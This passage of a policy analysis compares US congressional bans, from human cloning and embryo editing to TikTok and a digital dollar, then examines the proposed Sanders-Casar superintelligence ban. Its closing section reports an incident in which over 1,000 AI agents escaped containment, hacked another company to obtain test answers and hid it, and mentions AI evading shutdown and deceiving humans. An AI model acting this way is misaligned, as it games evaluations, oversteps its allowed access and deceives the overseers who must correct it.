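In June 2002 Sam Brownback tried and failed to bar patents on human organisms and on "a process of human cloning". The Patent Office was already rejecting such applications, but according to the Congressional Record, he told the Senate that a law was still needed because some people argued that an embryo was not a person.

In January 2004 Congress passed a shorter text by Dave Weldon, the House sponsor of the total ban. His rider stopped the Patent Office from spending money to issue patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism". Congress renewed it each year until 2011, when section 33 of the America Invents Act, a general reform of patent law, made the prohibition permanent. The enacted text doesn't mention processes, so it is less clear than Brownback's on whether someone could patent a method of cloning.

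The patent bar removes one commercial reason to clone people, but it doesn't forbid cloning them. It even lets others copy a cloning laboratory's results without paying for them.

### The rider on editing embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child and that child's descendants inherit the change. Congress has restricted it through the FDA's spending law since December 2015.

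A study can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden staff to review applications to edit embryos, the studies might have gone ahead by default. The rider therefore bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application for a study that would use human embryos with an intentional, inheritable genetic change. It treats any such application as never received, so the study can't begin.

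Congress kept the rider in the spending law for fiscal 2026. That law limits most of its money to a single fiscal year (U.S. Congress, 2026), and restrictions on that money normally last no longer than the year. On 1 September 2026 the House cleared a stopgap bill to fund the government through 11 December (Smith, 2026). Stopgap bills normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the rider will lapse after 11 December unless Congress renews it.

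The fiscal 2027 bill that the House passed on 4 June contains the rider as section 734. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the rider may be a step towards stricter limits, but Congress has passed it for more than ten years without going further.

The rider blocks applications, so it prevents edited babies only if the law requires an application. It therefore depends on the FDA's authority over embryos, as the cloning claim does. The agency has a stronger case for authority over editing than over cloning because the substances that edit DNA are manufactured products, much like the gene therapies it already approves. The FDA also applies the rider to mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on an inherited disease.

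Laboratories can still edit embryos with private money if they don't start a pregnancy. Scientists have recently edited single-cell human embryos, and others fear that this could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). A New York startup, Origin Genomics, wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, September 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). One argument for editing embryos is that patients treated by gene editing can still pass the mutation to their children (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*).

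In May 2025, groups including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents the industry, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. A ten-year moratorium in American law would be harder to undo than the rider, which lapses if Congress doesn't renew it. In 2019, a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft spending bill, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

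The table compares the federal measures.

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton's directive, 1997 | Federal money for cloning human beings | Private and state money | A president withdraws it |
| Dickey-Wicker rider | Federal money for making or destroying embryos in research | Private and state money; research on existing stem cells | Congress doesn't renew it |
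| FDA claim, 1998 | Attempts to clone a child without permission | Research cloning | The FDA or a court rejects it |
| Patent bar, 2004 | Patents on human organisms | All cloning | Congress repeals it |
| Embryo editing rider, 2015 | FDA review of plans to use edited embryos | Private laboratory research | Congress doesn't renew it |

### Whether partial measures lower the pressure for a ban

The argument that they do has five steps:

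1. Members of Congress are more willing to accept a flawed ban if they think someone is about to do what it forbids.
2. A partial measure makes that seem less likely, or makes it seem that the government could already stop it.
3. Groups that dislike the leading bill can point to the existing safeguard and don't have to pass a bill of their own.
4. A ban usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it can fail if only a few members decide to wait.
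5. The partial measure remains after the ban fails, and opponents can use it again the next time.

The 1998 debate is direct evidence for the second and third steps. In the Congressional Record, Feinstein argued that there was no need to rush because the FDA "has exercised jurisdiction to prevent it". Richard Durbin, who had a letter from the agency, said that Seed, who had no medical training, would fail its test for investigators. Kennedy had put the FDA's letter to him into the record the day before the vote.

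The industry made the same argument. Seachrist reported that a Biotechnology Industry Organization memo cited the FDA's authority as a reason to oppose the total ban, and that the drug manufacturers' association also preferred to leave cloning to the FDA. After the vote, Feldbaum told Seachrist that Congress didn't need to pass a law. Price thinks Feldbaum's group saw the agency as an easier route than Congress, which might have passed a badly worded ban that also stopped useful research.

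It is much harder to show that the FDA's claim changed the result. Feinstein, Kennedy and Durbin objected to the bill's effect on research and would almost certainly have voted against it anyway. Of the three Republicans who explained their opposition on the day of the vote, only William Roth cited the FDA's claim as a reason to wait. Even if all 12 Republicans who voted no had shared Roth's reason, their votes would have brought the total ban to 54, six short of cloture.

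The claim probably did more to weaken support for the narrow ban. Feldbaum said that if Congress did pass a ban, he would prefer the narrow one. But the FDA had already given his members most of what that ban offered by opposing Seed's plans and leaving research cloning alone. This would explain why the industry did nothing to revive the narrow ban after the total ban failed, though nobody has shown that it was the reason.

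The FDA's claim of authority over human cloning did not reassure opponents of embryo research. Richard Armey, the House majority leader, called it "morally obtuse" to regulate human cloning as if it were a drug. Judd Gregg, a sponsor of the total ban, said the question was too important to leave to an agency. An FDA official repeated the claim to a House subcommittee in March 2001, but the House passed the total ban four months later. The Judiciary Committee had cited doubts about the FDA's authority as an argument for the bill. The claim therefore reduced pressure for a ban mainly among people who worried most about an unsafe experiment on a child.

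This whole argument may have cause and effect backwards. Congress may pass partial measures because it can't agree on a ban, in which case they are the most it will ever pass, and without them there would be no rule at all. The order of events supports this explanation for patents. Weldon's rider became law after the Senate had failed to agree on a ban, so it can't have caused that failure. It was also easier to pass because it was part of a spending bill and did not stop anyone's research.

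The FDA's claim came before the first Senate vote, so it could have had some effect. Agencies can act before Congress holds a hearing, as the executive branch did with AI models in 2026, and members then debate a ban with a safeguard already in place. But the dispute over research cloning alone was enough to stop both bans. There is little sign that senators would have agreed on a text without the FDA's claim, though it gave them a respectable reason to wait.

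After the subcommittee dropped the embryo editing rider in 2019, members restored it but did not pass a permanent law. They may have lacked the votes for one, or they may have seen no need for one with the rider in place.

### What Congress lost by not passing a ban

Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human. Javitt and Hudson found no documented case in 2003, and they called the claims of the Raelians, the sect behind the company Clonaid, unsubstantiated.

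This doesn't show that a ban was unnecessary, because cloning a child was probably too difficult for most of the period. The Oregon laboratory that first made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013 had also tried to clone monkeys. The New Atlantis reports that in 2010 one of its monkey pregnancies lasted 81 days before it miscarried. Chinese scientists did not announce the first monkeys cloned by somatic cell nuclear transfer until 2018.

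Comparing countries doesn't show whether a ban makes a difference either. More than 30 had banned all human cloning by 2005, but no country, with or without a ban, has had a verified cloned birth. The record also doesn't show that the partial measures worked. Javitt and Hudson thought the FDA had deterred would-be cloners, "at least, publicly", but a successful cloner who kept quiet might never be found.

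Heritable editing is much easier than cloning. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no specific criminal penalty, and a court later sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally. His case suggests that guidelines and professional norms don't stop everyone once a technique is fairly easy, and that the difficulty of cloning has probably done more to prevent it than the partial measures have.

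The consequences of Congress's failure to ban cloning also depend on which ban it should have passed. A total ban would have outlawed the work of scientists in Oregon who legally cloned human embryos and took them apart for their cells. Supporters of the narrow ban can't yet point to a cloned child whose birth their bill would have prevented. But the FDA refuses permission to clone a child because cloning is unsafe. If scientists ever made it as safe as IVF, the agency would lose its stated reason to refuse just when more people might want to try it.

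## Other bans compared: those that stalled and those that passed

Disputes over scope, unclear definitions, preemption and partial measures all appear in the cloning record. One case can't show which matters most, but comparing other bans gives some idea. Since 1988 Congress has banned guns that metal detectors miss, the farming of fetuses for their tissue, plastic microbeads in cosmetics, TikTok under Chinese ownership and, in July 2026, a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. It has not banned human-animal hybrids, bump stocks or the government's use of facial recognition, though members have introduced bills to ban each of them more than once. The most useful comparisons are between bans that had similar subjects, opponents or routes through Congress.

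### Fetus farming and human-animal hybrids

The Fetus Farming Prohibition Act of 2006 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to acquire fetal tissue knowing that a woman became pregnant in order to supply it, or that the fetus grew in an animal's uterus. There were no confirmed reports of anyone doing either. On 18 July 2006 the Senate passed the bill 100 to 0 and the House passed it 425 to 0. President Bush signed it the next day, but the same Congress never voted on a cloning ban.

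The bill covered only the part of the subject on which Sam Brownback, Dianne Feinstein, Edward Kennedy and Orrin Hatch all agreed. Scientists who wanted stem cells took them from embryos about five days old, so the bill did not restrict their work, and opponents of embryo research could support it too. It made taking the tissue a crime but did not forbid implanting an embryo, so nobody could object that it condemned embryos to death, which was the objection Dave Weldon's side made to the narrow cloning bans. The Senate voted under an agreement that also covered two stem cell bills, allowed no amendments and required 60 votes to pass each bill. Tom Daschle and Brownback had failed to reach a similar agreement on cloning in 2002.

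Bills against human-animal hybrids go back to 2005, and President Bush asked Congress for a ban in his 2006 State of the Union address. The Senate voted on a ban on 26 May 2021, when Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican, offered it as an amendment to a large research funding bill. The amendment set penalties of up to ten years in prison and a civil fine of $1 million or twice the offender's gain, whichever was greater. Debate took about two minutes (Congressional Record, 2021). Braun said that researchers in China had just made an embryo that was part monkey and part human and studied it for weeks. Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, replied that the amendment would undermine research that could lead to new treatments and organ transplants.

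Braun's amendment needed 60 votes and failed 48 to 49. Fox News reported that all the votes in favour came from Republicans, and all those against came from Democrats and two independents. Even if the three absent senators had voted yes, it would have been nine votes short.

The amendment listed ten kinds of forbidden hybrid. Some, such as an animal with a human brain or a human face, would probably alarm almost anybody. But the list also covered embryos that nobody meant to implant, including any made by putting a human nucleus into an animal's egg, which is a way to do research cloning without human eggs. So the amendment revived the dispute over scope that had already stopped the cloning bills.

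The wording was also poor. One item covered a human embryo containing enough animal material to make its "membership in the species Homo sapiens uncertain", but the text gave no test for deciding when that was the case. Another clause protected research that puts human tissue into animals, but only where the rest of the section did not prohibit it. The biotechnology industry had complained about the same circular protection in the cloning bill of 1998.

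Christopher Smith, a New Jersey Republican, had introduced a House version the day before Braun's vote. That bill, the *Human-Animal Chimera Prohibition Act of 2021* (LegiScan, 2021), died in committee. Smith and three other Republicans tried again in March 2025 with the *Human-Animal Chimera Prohibition Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which has not left the House Judiciary Committee.

These two bans interested many of the same politicians and scientists, and their subjects overlapped. The 2006 act covers tissue from a human fetus grown in an animal, and Braun's amendment would have made it a crime to put a human embryo into an animal's womb. An amendment limited to such embryo transfers and to animals with human brains or faces might have passed easily. This is a guess, because nobody offered one, and the Senate had also become more partisan in the 15 years between the votes.

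### Undetectable guns and bump stocks

In the 1980s, members of Congress worried that someone would make a plastic gun that could pass through airport security. The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 forbids making, selling or possessing a gun that is harder to find with a metal detector than a test object containing 3.7 ounces of steel. The gun's main parts must also show up properly on an X-ray. The House passed the bill 413 to 4, the Senate passed it on a voice vote, and President Reagan signed it.

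The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main lobby for gun owners, had opposed an earlier proposal that required much more metal. It accepted the lower figure, which affected no gun then on the market. The act also exempted existing guns and was set to expire after ten years. Congress has renewed it several times, most recently in a 2024 spending law. By 2013 people could print plastic guns with a removable piece of metal, and Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, tried to require metal that could not be removed. Republican senators objected, and Congress renewed the act unchanged.

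A bump stock replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder. It lets the rifle slide back and forth with its own recoil, so the trigger keeps hitting the shooter's finger. In her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that a rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute, while a professional pulling the trigger by hand can fire up to 180.

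In October 2017 a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a music festival in Las Vegas. Within days, members of Congress introduced bills to ban the devices. Polls found that large majorities of Americans wanted a ban, but none of the bills passed. The NRA opposed a new law and asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to review the devices instead. The ATF had decided more than ten times that bump stocks were legal, but in 2018 it issued a rule that classed them as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in.

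Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned in 2018 that the ATF lacked the power to impose one and that "legislation is the only way to ban bump stocks". The Supreme Court agreed that the ATF lacked that power and struck down its rule by six votes to three in June 2024. The law defines a machine gun as one that fires "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger", and the majority held that a rifle with a bump stock fires only one shot each time the trigger functions. Sotomayor noted that the NRA's own president had proposed the trigger phrase to Congress in 1934.

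Four days after the ruling, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a ban on bump stocks. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, objected and said the bill went too far, according to Roll Call's *Senate Democrats try maneuver to pass ban on ‘bump stocks’* (2024). He told the Senate that it would outlaw "literally any item" that made a gun easier, and sometimes safer, to fire, Fox News reported. Some Republicans supported a ban, and the issue had divided the party, Foran, Rimmer and Barrett reported for CNN. Congress has still not passed a ban.

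Ricketts probably exaggerated, but bump stocks are hard to define. The 1934 law describes how a gun works, so it doesn't cover a device that produces the same effect in a different way. The first bills after Las Vegas instead described the effect, covering devices "designed … to accelerate the rate of fire" of a semiautomatic rifle, a phrase that might include some ordinary replacement triggers. Shooters can also get the effect without any device, by hooking the trigger finger through a belt loop. The cloning drafters faced the same choice between banning a technique and banning a result.

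The bump stock rule is also the best available test of whether a partial measure lowers the pressure for a ban. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress could amend the law and "perhaps would have done so already" if the ATF had kept to its earlier view. Interest in Congress did slow after the agency acted, according to nm.news, a New Mexico news site. But the Court removed the rule in 2024, and more than two years later Congress has not passed a ban. That is weak evidence against Alito's view, because the ATF acted when the public was most angry, and by the time the Court ruled, the shooting was almost seven years old and most people had moved on. Congress also passed nothing in the 14 months between the shooting and the final rule, though members knew for most of that time that a rule was likely. The rule probably made a ban less likely, but a ban might well have failed anyway.

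The NRA took part in both disputes. It could accept a ban in 1988 because no gun owner would lose anything. In 2018 the ATF estimated that Americans had bought between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks, and many other gun owners feared that a broad definition would cover their own equipment.

### Microbeads and facial recognition

Plastic microbeads are tiny particles that companies put in face scrubs and toothpaste. After they wash down the drain, many pass through sewage treatment into lakes and rivers. The Microbead-Free Waters Act of 2015 bans rinse-off products that contain solid plastic particles under five millimetres meant to scrub or clean the body. That December, the House passed it by voice vote, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and President Obama signed it.

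The largest cosmetics companies had already promised to stop using microbeads, and they could use salt or ground nut shells instead. Illinois had passed the first state ban in 2014, and several other states had followed with laws that differed on points such as whether biodegradable plastic was allowed. California's, signed in October 2015, was among the strictest. The federal act voids any state restriction on the same products that is not identical to its own. Environmental groups could accept this limit on state laws because the federal ban had no exception for biodegradable plastic and stopped production in July 2017, two and a half years before California's law was to take effect. The preemption bargain worked as well as it can here because the federal rule was about as strict as the strictest state's, so companies got a single rule and advocates gave up very little.

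The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, first introduced in 2020, would stop federal agencies from using facial recognition until Congress passed a law allowing it. It would also withhold some grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar limits. The first version failed to advance, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. They did so again in 2023. Every sponsor named in that year's announcement from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use*, was a Democrat or Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats. None of these bills has reached a floor vote.

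In February 2026 Jayapal and three Democratic senators introduced a much narrower bill, which would ban facial recognition only at the two main immigration agencies, but still no Republican joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). A bill to limit facial recognition at airports has drawn more Republican support. Its sponsors are Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Roger Marshall signed a letter that led to a federal audit of the airport programme, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*. But the bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since May 2025, according to LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025).

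Unlike the cloning bans, the facial recognition moratorium did not have clear majority support among Americans. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 46 per cent said widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society and 27 per cent said it would be bad. Congress is divided more over whether to stop the technology at all than over how much of it to stop. Police forces and border agencies wanted to keep a tool they were already using. The companies that sold it had an ally in the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with industry funding, whose vice president defended the technology as an effective way to check identity.

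As with microbeads, some cities and states acted on facial recognition without waiting for Congress, and some large companies stepped back voluntarily. In June 2020 Amazon stopped selling the technology to the police for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. It later extended the pause indefinitely. But police forces could still buy from other firms, whereas the cosmetics companies had a cheap substitute for microbeads and nobody else depended on the beads.

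### TikTok and the digital dollar

The 2024 TikTok law gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, about nine months to sell the American business. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies could not legally distribute or support the app in the United States, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0, and the House passed it 352 to 65 in March 2024. The Senate did not take it up, so House leaders put a revised version into a foreign aid package that included money for Ukraine and Israel. The House passed that part of the package 360 to 58, and the Senate passed the whole package 79 to 18. President Biden signed it on 24 April.

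TikTok had a large lobbying budget and about 170 million American users, who called their representatives in great numbers. The ban also lacked broad public support, which fell from 50 per cent of adults in March 2023 to 32 per cent in the summer of 2024, according to Pew. Members of both parties voted for the law mainly because security officials told them that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. The law named TikTok and ByteDance, so there was little disagreement over what to ban.

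Enforcement went less well. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline. On 20 January President Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020 but now wanted to save it, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the delay several times, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was well under way. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture with new investors and kept a stake just under the law's 20 per cent limit for a Chinese owner. A ban that passes Congress and survives in court can therefore still depend on a president's willingness to enforce it.

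The ban on a digital dollar took longer to pass and attracted far less attention. A central bank digital currency (CBDC) would be digital money that people hold as a claim on the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, whereas money in a bank account is a claim on a commercial bank. Critics feared the government could use it to watch or control what people buy. Tom Emmer, a Minnesota Republican, sponsored a bill to ban a CBDC. The House passed the bill in 2024 and passed a new version by 219 to 210 on 17 July 2025, according to his office's *Whip Emmer's CBDC Ban Legislation Sent to Senate*. Almost all the votes in favour came from Republicans, and the Senate did not vote on either bill.

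In Duke University's *The CBDC Conspiracy Theory That Became Law* (2026), lecturer Lee Reiners, who thinks the case for a digital dollar is weak, describes what happened next. Republican leaders promised to put the ban into the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it. In April 2026 House Republicans added it to a bill renewing a foreign surveillance programme, and the Senate sent back a version without it. A ban then went into the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, the largest housing bill in decades. The Senate passed the act 85 to 5 and the House passed it 358 to 32, according to The Defiant's *Congress Passes Fed CBDC Ban Through 2030, Sends Bill to Trump*.

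President Trump cancelled the bill's signing ceremony on the day it was due to take place (Baker McKenzie, *The Digital Dollar Freeze*, 2026). The bill became law on 11 July without his signature, as happens when a president neither signs nor vetoes a bill in time while Congress is in session. It bars the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, directly or through an intermediary, until the end of 2030 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

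The housing bill needed votes from Democrats, who had opposed Emmer's ban almost unanimously but accepted a temporary version to get the rest of the bill. Some House Republicans threatened to block the bill unless the ban was permanent and also stopped the Federal Reserve from studying the idea. They lost, and most then voted for the bill. Unlike Weldon with the narrow cloning ban, they preferred a partial ban to none.

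It also helped that the ban took almost nothing from anyone. Jerome Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2026, had promised not to issue a digital dollar, and his successor, Kevin Warsh, called the idea "a bad policy choice". Banks wanted the ban because customers might move their deposits into a digital dollar. As the Duke University article points out, cryptocurrency companies had promised to replace the banks, but they wanted the ban too. A digital dollar would compete with stablecoins, the privately issued tokens that track the dollar's value.

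The definition has a large gap. It covers only a currency recorded on a distributed ledger, the kind of shared database that cryptocurrencies use, so a digital dollar on an ordinary central database appears to be legal. The European Central Bank is considering that design for a digital euro. There is no sign that this gap lost the ban any votes.

### Which factors separate the two groups

The table describes each ban as it stood when Congress last dealt with it.

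| Ban | Scope agreed | Clear definition | Organised losers | Overrides state law | Vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable guns | Yes | Yes, by a metal test | No | No | Free-standing | Passed 1988 |
| Fetus farming | Yes | Yes | No | No | Free-standing | Passed 2006 |
| Microbeads | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, a ceiling | Free-standing | Passed 2015 |
| TikTok | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes, ByteDance and users | No | Foreign aid package | Passed 2024, enforcement delayed |
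| Digital dollar | No | No, a gap | No | No | Housing bill | Passed 2026, until 2030 |
| Human-animal hybrids | No | No | Yes, researchers | No | Free-standing and as an amendment | Stalled |
| Bump stocks | No | No | Yes, gun owners and makers | No | Free-standing | Stalled after an agency rule |
| Facial recognition | No | Yes | Yes, police and agencies | No | Free-standing | Stalled |

A rough way to compare the factors is to count how many of the eight results each one predicts correctly on its own. Random guessing would get four right on average. The factor in the last row, whether anyone was already doing what the ban would prohibit, is a measure of urgency.

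| Prediction | Correct | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A ban passes if members agree on its scope | 7 of 8 | Digital dollar |
| A ban passes if it has no organised losers | 7 of 8 | TikTok |
| A ban passes if its definition is clear | 6 of 8 | Digital dollar, facial recognition |
| A ban passes if it is part of a larger bill | 4 of 8 | Undetectable guns, fetus farming, microbeads, hybrids |
| A ban passes if it overrides state law | 4 of 8 | Undetectable guns, fetus farming, TikTok, digital dollar |
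| A ban passes if someone is already doing the thing | 2 of 8 | All except microbeads and TikTok |

Agreement on scope and the absence of organised losers each correctly predict whether a ban passed in seven of the eight cases, and the narrow cloning ban helps to choose between them. The biotechnology industry supported that ban and no legitimate business stood to lose from it, yet it failed in 2001, 2003 and 2007 because members disagreed on its scope. If it counts as a ninth case, agreement on scope is right in eight of nine and the absence of losers in seven, which makes agreement on scope the better predictor by a small margin. For someone planning a ban, though, organised losers may be more useful to look for, because they usually make themselves known early, while disagreement on scope can stay hidden until members see a text.

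The most surprising result is how poorly urgency explains which bans passed. Nobody was known to be making an undetectable gun in 1988, farming fetuses in 2006 or building a digital dollar in 2026, and Congress banned all three. Americans already owned hundreds of thousands of bump stocks when one was used in the worst mass shooting in modern American history, and Congress did not ban them. Some people profit from or enjoy a practice that already exists, so they have reason to oppose a ban. These cases weaken the argument that cloning bans failed because cloning a child seemed remote. That remoteness should have made a narrow ban easier to pass, and the total ban would also have stopped research that was not remote.

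Popularity is no better at predicting which bans pass, at least among the four with good polling. Most people supported a ban on bump stocks, which failed, and only a third supported a ban on TikTok, which passed. About half had no opinion on a digital dollar when the Cato Institute asked in 2023. The outcome in Congress matched the polls only for facial recognition.

Only one of the eight cases involved preemption, so they provide little evidence about its effect. Preemption clearly helped the microbeads ban pass, but that ban also had an agreed scope and no serious opponents, and it might have passed even as a federal floor that let states set stricter rules.

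Whether a ban was attached to a larger bill doesn't by itself separate the bans that passed from those that stalled, but it does seem to matter in combination with scope and opposition. All three bans that passed as separate bills had an agreed scope and no organised group that stood to lose. The TikTok and digital dollar bans each had one of the two, and each passed inside a bill that many members wanted for other reasons. The hybrid ban had neither, and lost even though Braun attached it to a popular research bill. The digital dollar ban is the clearest evidence that a larger bill can help, since the House had already passed it twice on its own and the Senate had ignored it. The evidence from TikTok is weaker, because a bill with 352 votes in the House might have passed the Senate alone. The choice of larger bill may matter too, since the cloning moratorium that Trent Lott attached to a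 troubled energy bill in 2001 failed.

### How far eight cases can go

Eight cases is a very small sample. If a coin flip decided each entry in the table, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least one of the six factors matched the results in seven or more cases. The entries are also judgments by someone who knew the results. It is easy to see agreement on scope in a bill that passed by 100 to 0, and a gun owner might say that the scope of the bump stock bills was clear but wrong.

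The choice of cases is a bigger problem. All eight became well known because they either passed or failed visibly. The list has no ban that everyone agreed on and that hurt nobody but that Congress never got around to, because such bans leave little record. If there are many of them, agreement on scope matters much less than the table suggests. Baumgartner and colleagues avoided this problem in their lobbying study by choosing issues at random before knowing how each would end, but nobody seems to have done the same for proposed bans.

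A bill with one of these problems also usually has the other two, because a wide ban hurts more people, who then organise and argue that the definition is too vague. Bump stocks and hybrids are both examples, but it isn't possible to tell from these cases which problem came first.

The TikTok law fits the general pattern worst. It passed the Senate with 79 votes despite a rich opponent, millions of unhappy users and falling public support. Its supporters could say that the loser was a company under the influence of a foreign rival, which few members wanted to defend. The law also banned an owner rather than a technology, since Americans could keep using the app if it was sold. It may therefore have more in common with trade sanctions than with a ban on cloning. But the year of delay that followed suggests that its opponents found influence in the White House after failing in Congress.

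## Proposals to ban superintelligence and pause frontier AI

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and place a moratorium on a much larger group of AI systems. Most of its immediate effect would come from the moratorium.

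### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The ban would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The moratorium would stop work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The moratorium would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

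After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell an advanced system. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would watch for dangerous capabilities, such as getting around a shutdown command, and supervise their removal. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

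People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, compares this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a firm or taking away its right to operate. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and using export controls to stop other countries from building it.

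The sponsors' main evidence was an incident that became public in July. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

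The sponsors' summary includes no provision on state law, and a national ban hardly needs one. But once the pause ended and the department began granting charters, states might want to add their own conditions, and companies would then ask Congress to bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones.

The bill had no number when Roll Call reported on it on 23 September. Earlier that month, the trade site Forkast reported that it had no co-sponsors and called it a legislative marker. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules. Neither chamber has voted on it, and it will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

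Sanders and Casar can try again under Democratic control, but without Republican partners they don't yet meet the test of serious sponsorship that the cloning bills met. They may also have presidential candidates in mind. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives see the ban as a top priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates as well as Congress. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that two governors thought likely to run, Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, had each brought out AI measures that month.

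### Whether the ban covers models already on sale

A system would count as superintelligence if it met either of two tests, one about its performance and one about its power to harm.

The performance test narrowed within three weeks. The 3 September summary covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. According to Stan, the 23 September text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

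Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that equals human reasoning, while superintelligence means AI that exceeds it. The September summary set the threshold at matching humans, so the ban would have covered AGI too. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the proposed ban would have applied to Astra.

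The later wording probably avoids this, but it does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. The table gives a rough judgment of whether the best models on sale in late 2026 would fall under each version.

| The system is compared with | Equals people across a broad range of tasks (3 September) | Beats people at most tasks (23 September) |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Yes | Probably |
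| A trained professional in each field | Probably | Unclear |
| The best specialist in each field | Unclear | Probably not |
| All of humanity working together | No | No |

The answer also depends on how a court defines a domain. If domains are school subjects, the best models outperform the average adult in nearly all of them. If domains are occupations, they include nursing, teaching small children and repairing boilers, and it is hard to say how much of that work is cognitive.

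Judges usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a court might well read the ban narrowly enough to exclude current models. But engineers who risk 20 years in prison can't safely count on that ruling, so the ban would probably deter more work than it prohibits.

The words "can easily be modified" would widen the test further. A model can often do much more with better tools, more time or copies of itself to work with. A developer would therefore have to test its model and also predict what the model could do after other people modified it.

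The harm test covers a system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which, according to the September summary, includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Nobody can test this directly, so testers would have to measure narrower abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or persuading people, and judge whether together they would be enough. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system could do something that has never happened. The word "undermining" is looser, and someone might argue that it covers a model that writes effective propaganda.

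Casar also told reporters that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters because existing models already show some of these traits. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating in the July incident, which looks very much like deceiving humans.

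Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) mainly argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Sanders and Casar could reply that they intend this because companies shouldn't sell models they can't control. They could add that the department would supervise the removal of a dangerous capability and would destroy a system only if it was superintelligent. But Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI, whereas a broad reading of "deceive humans" would cover most chatbots.

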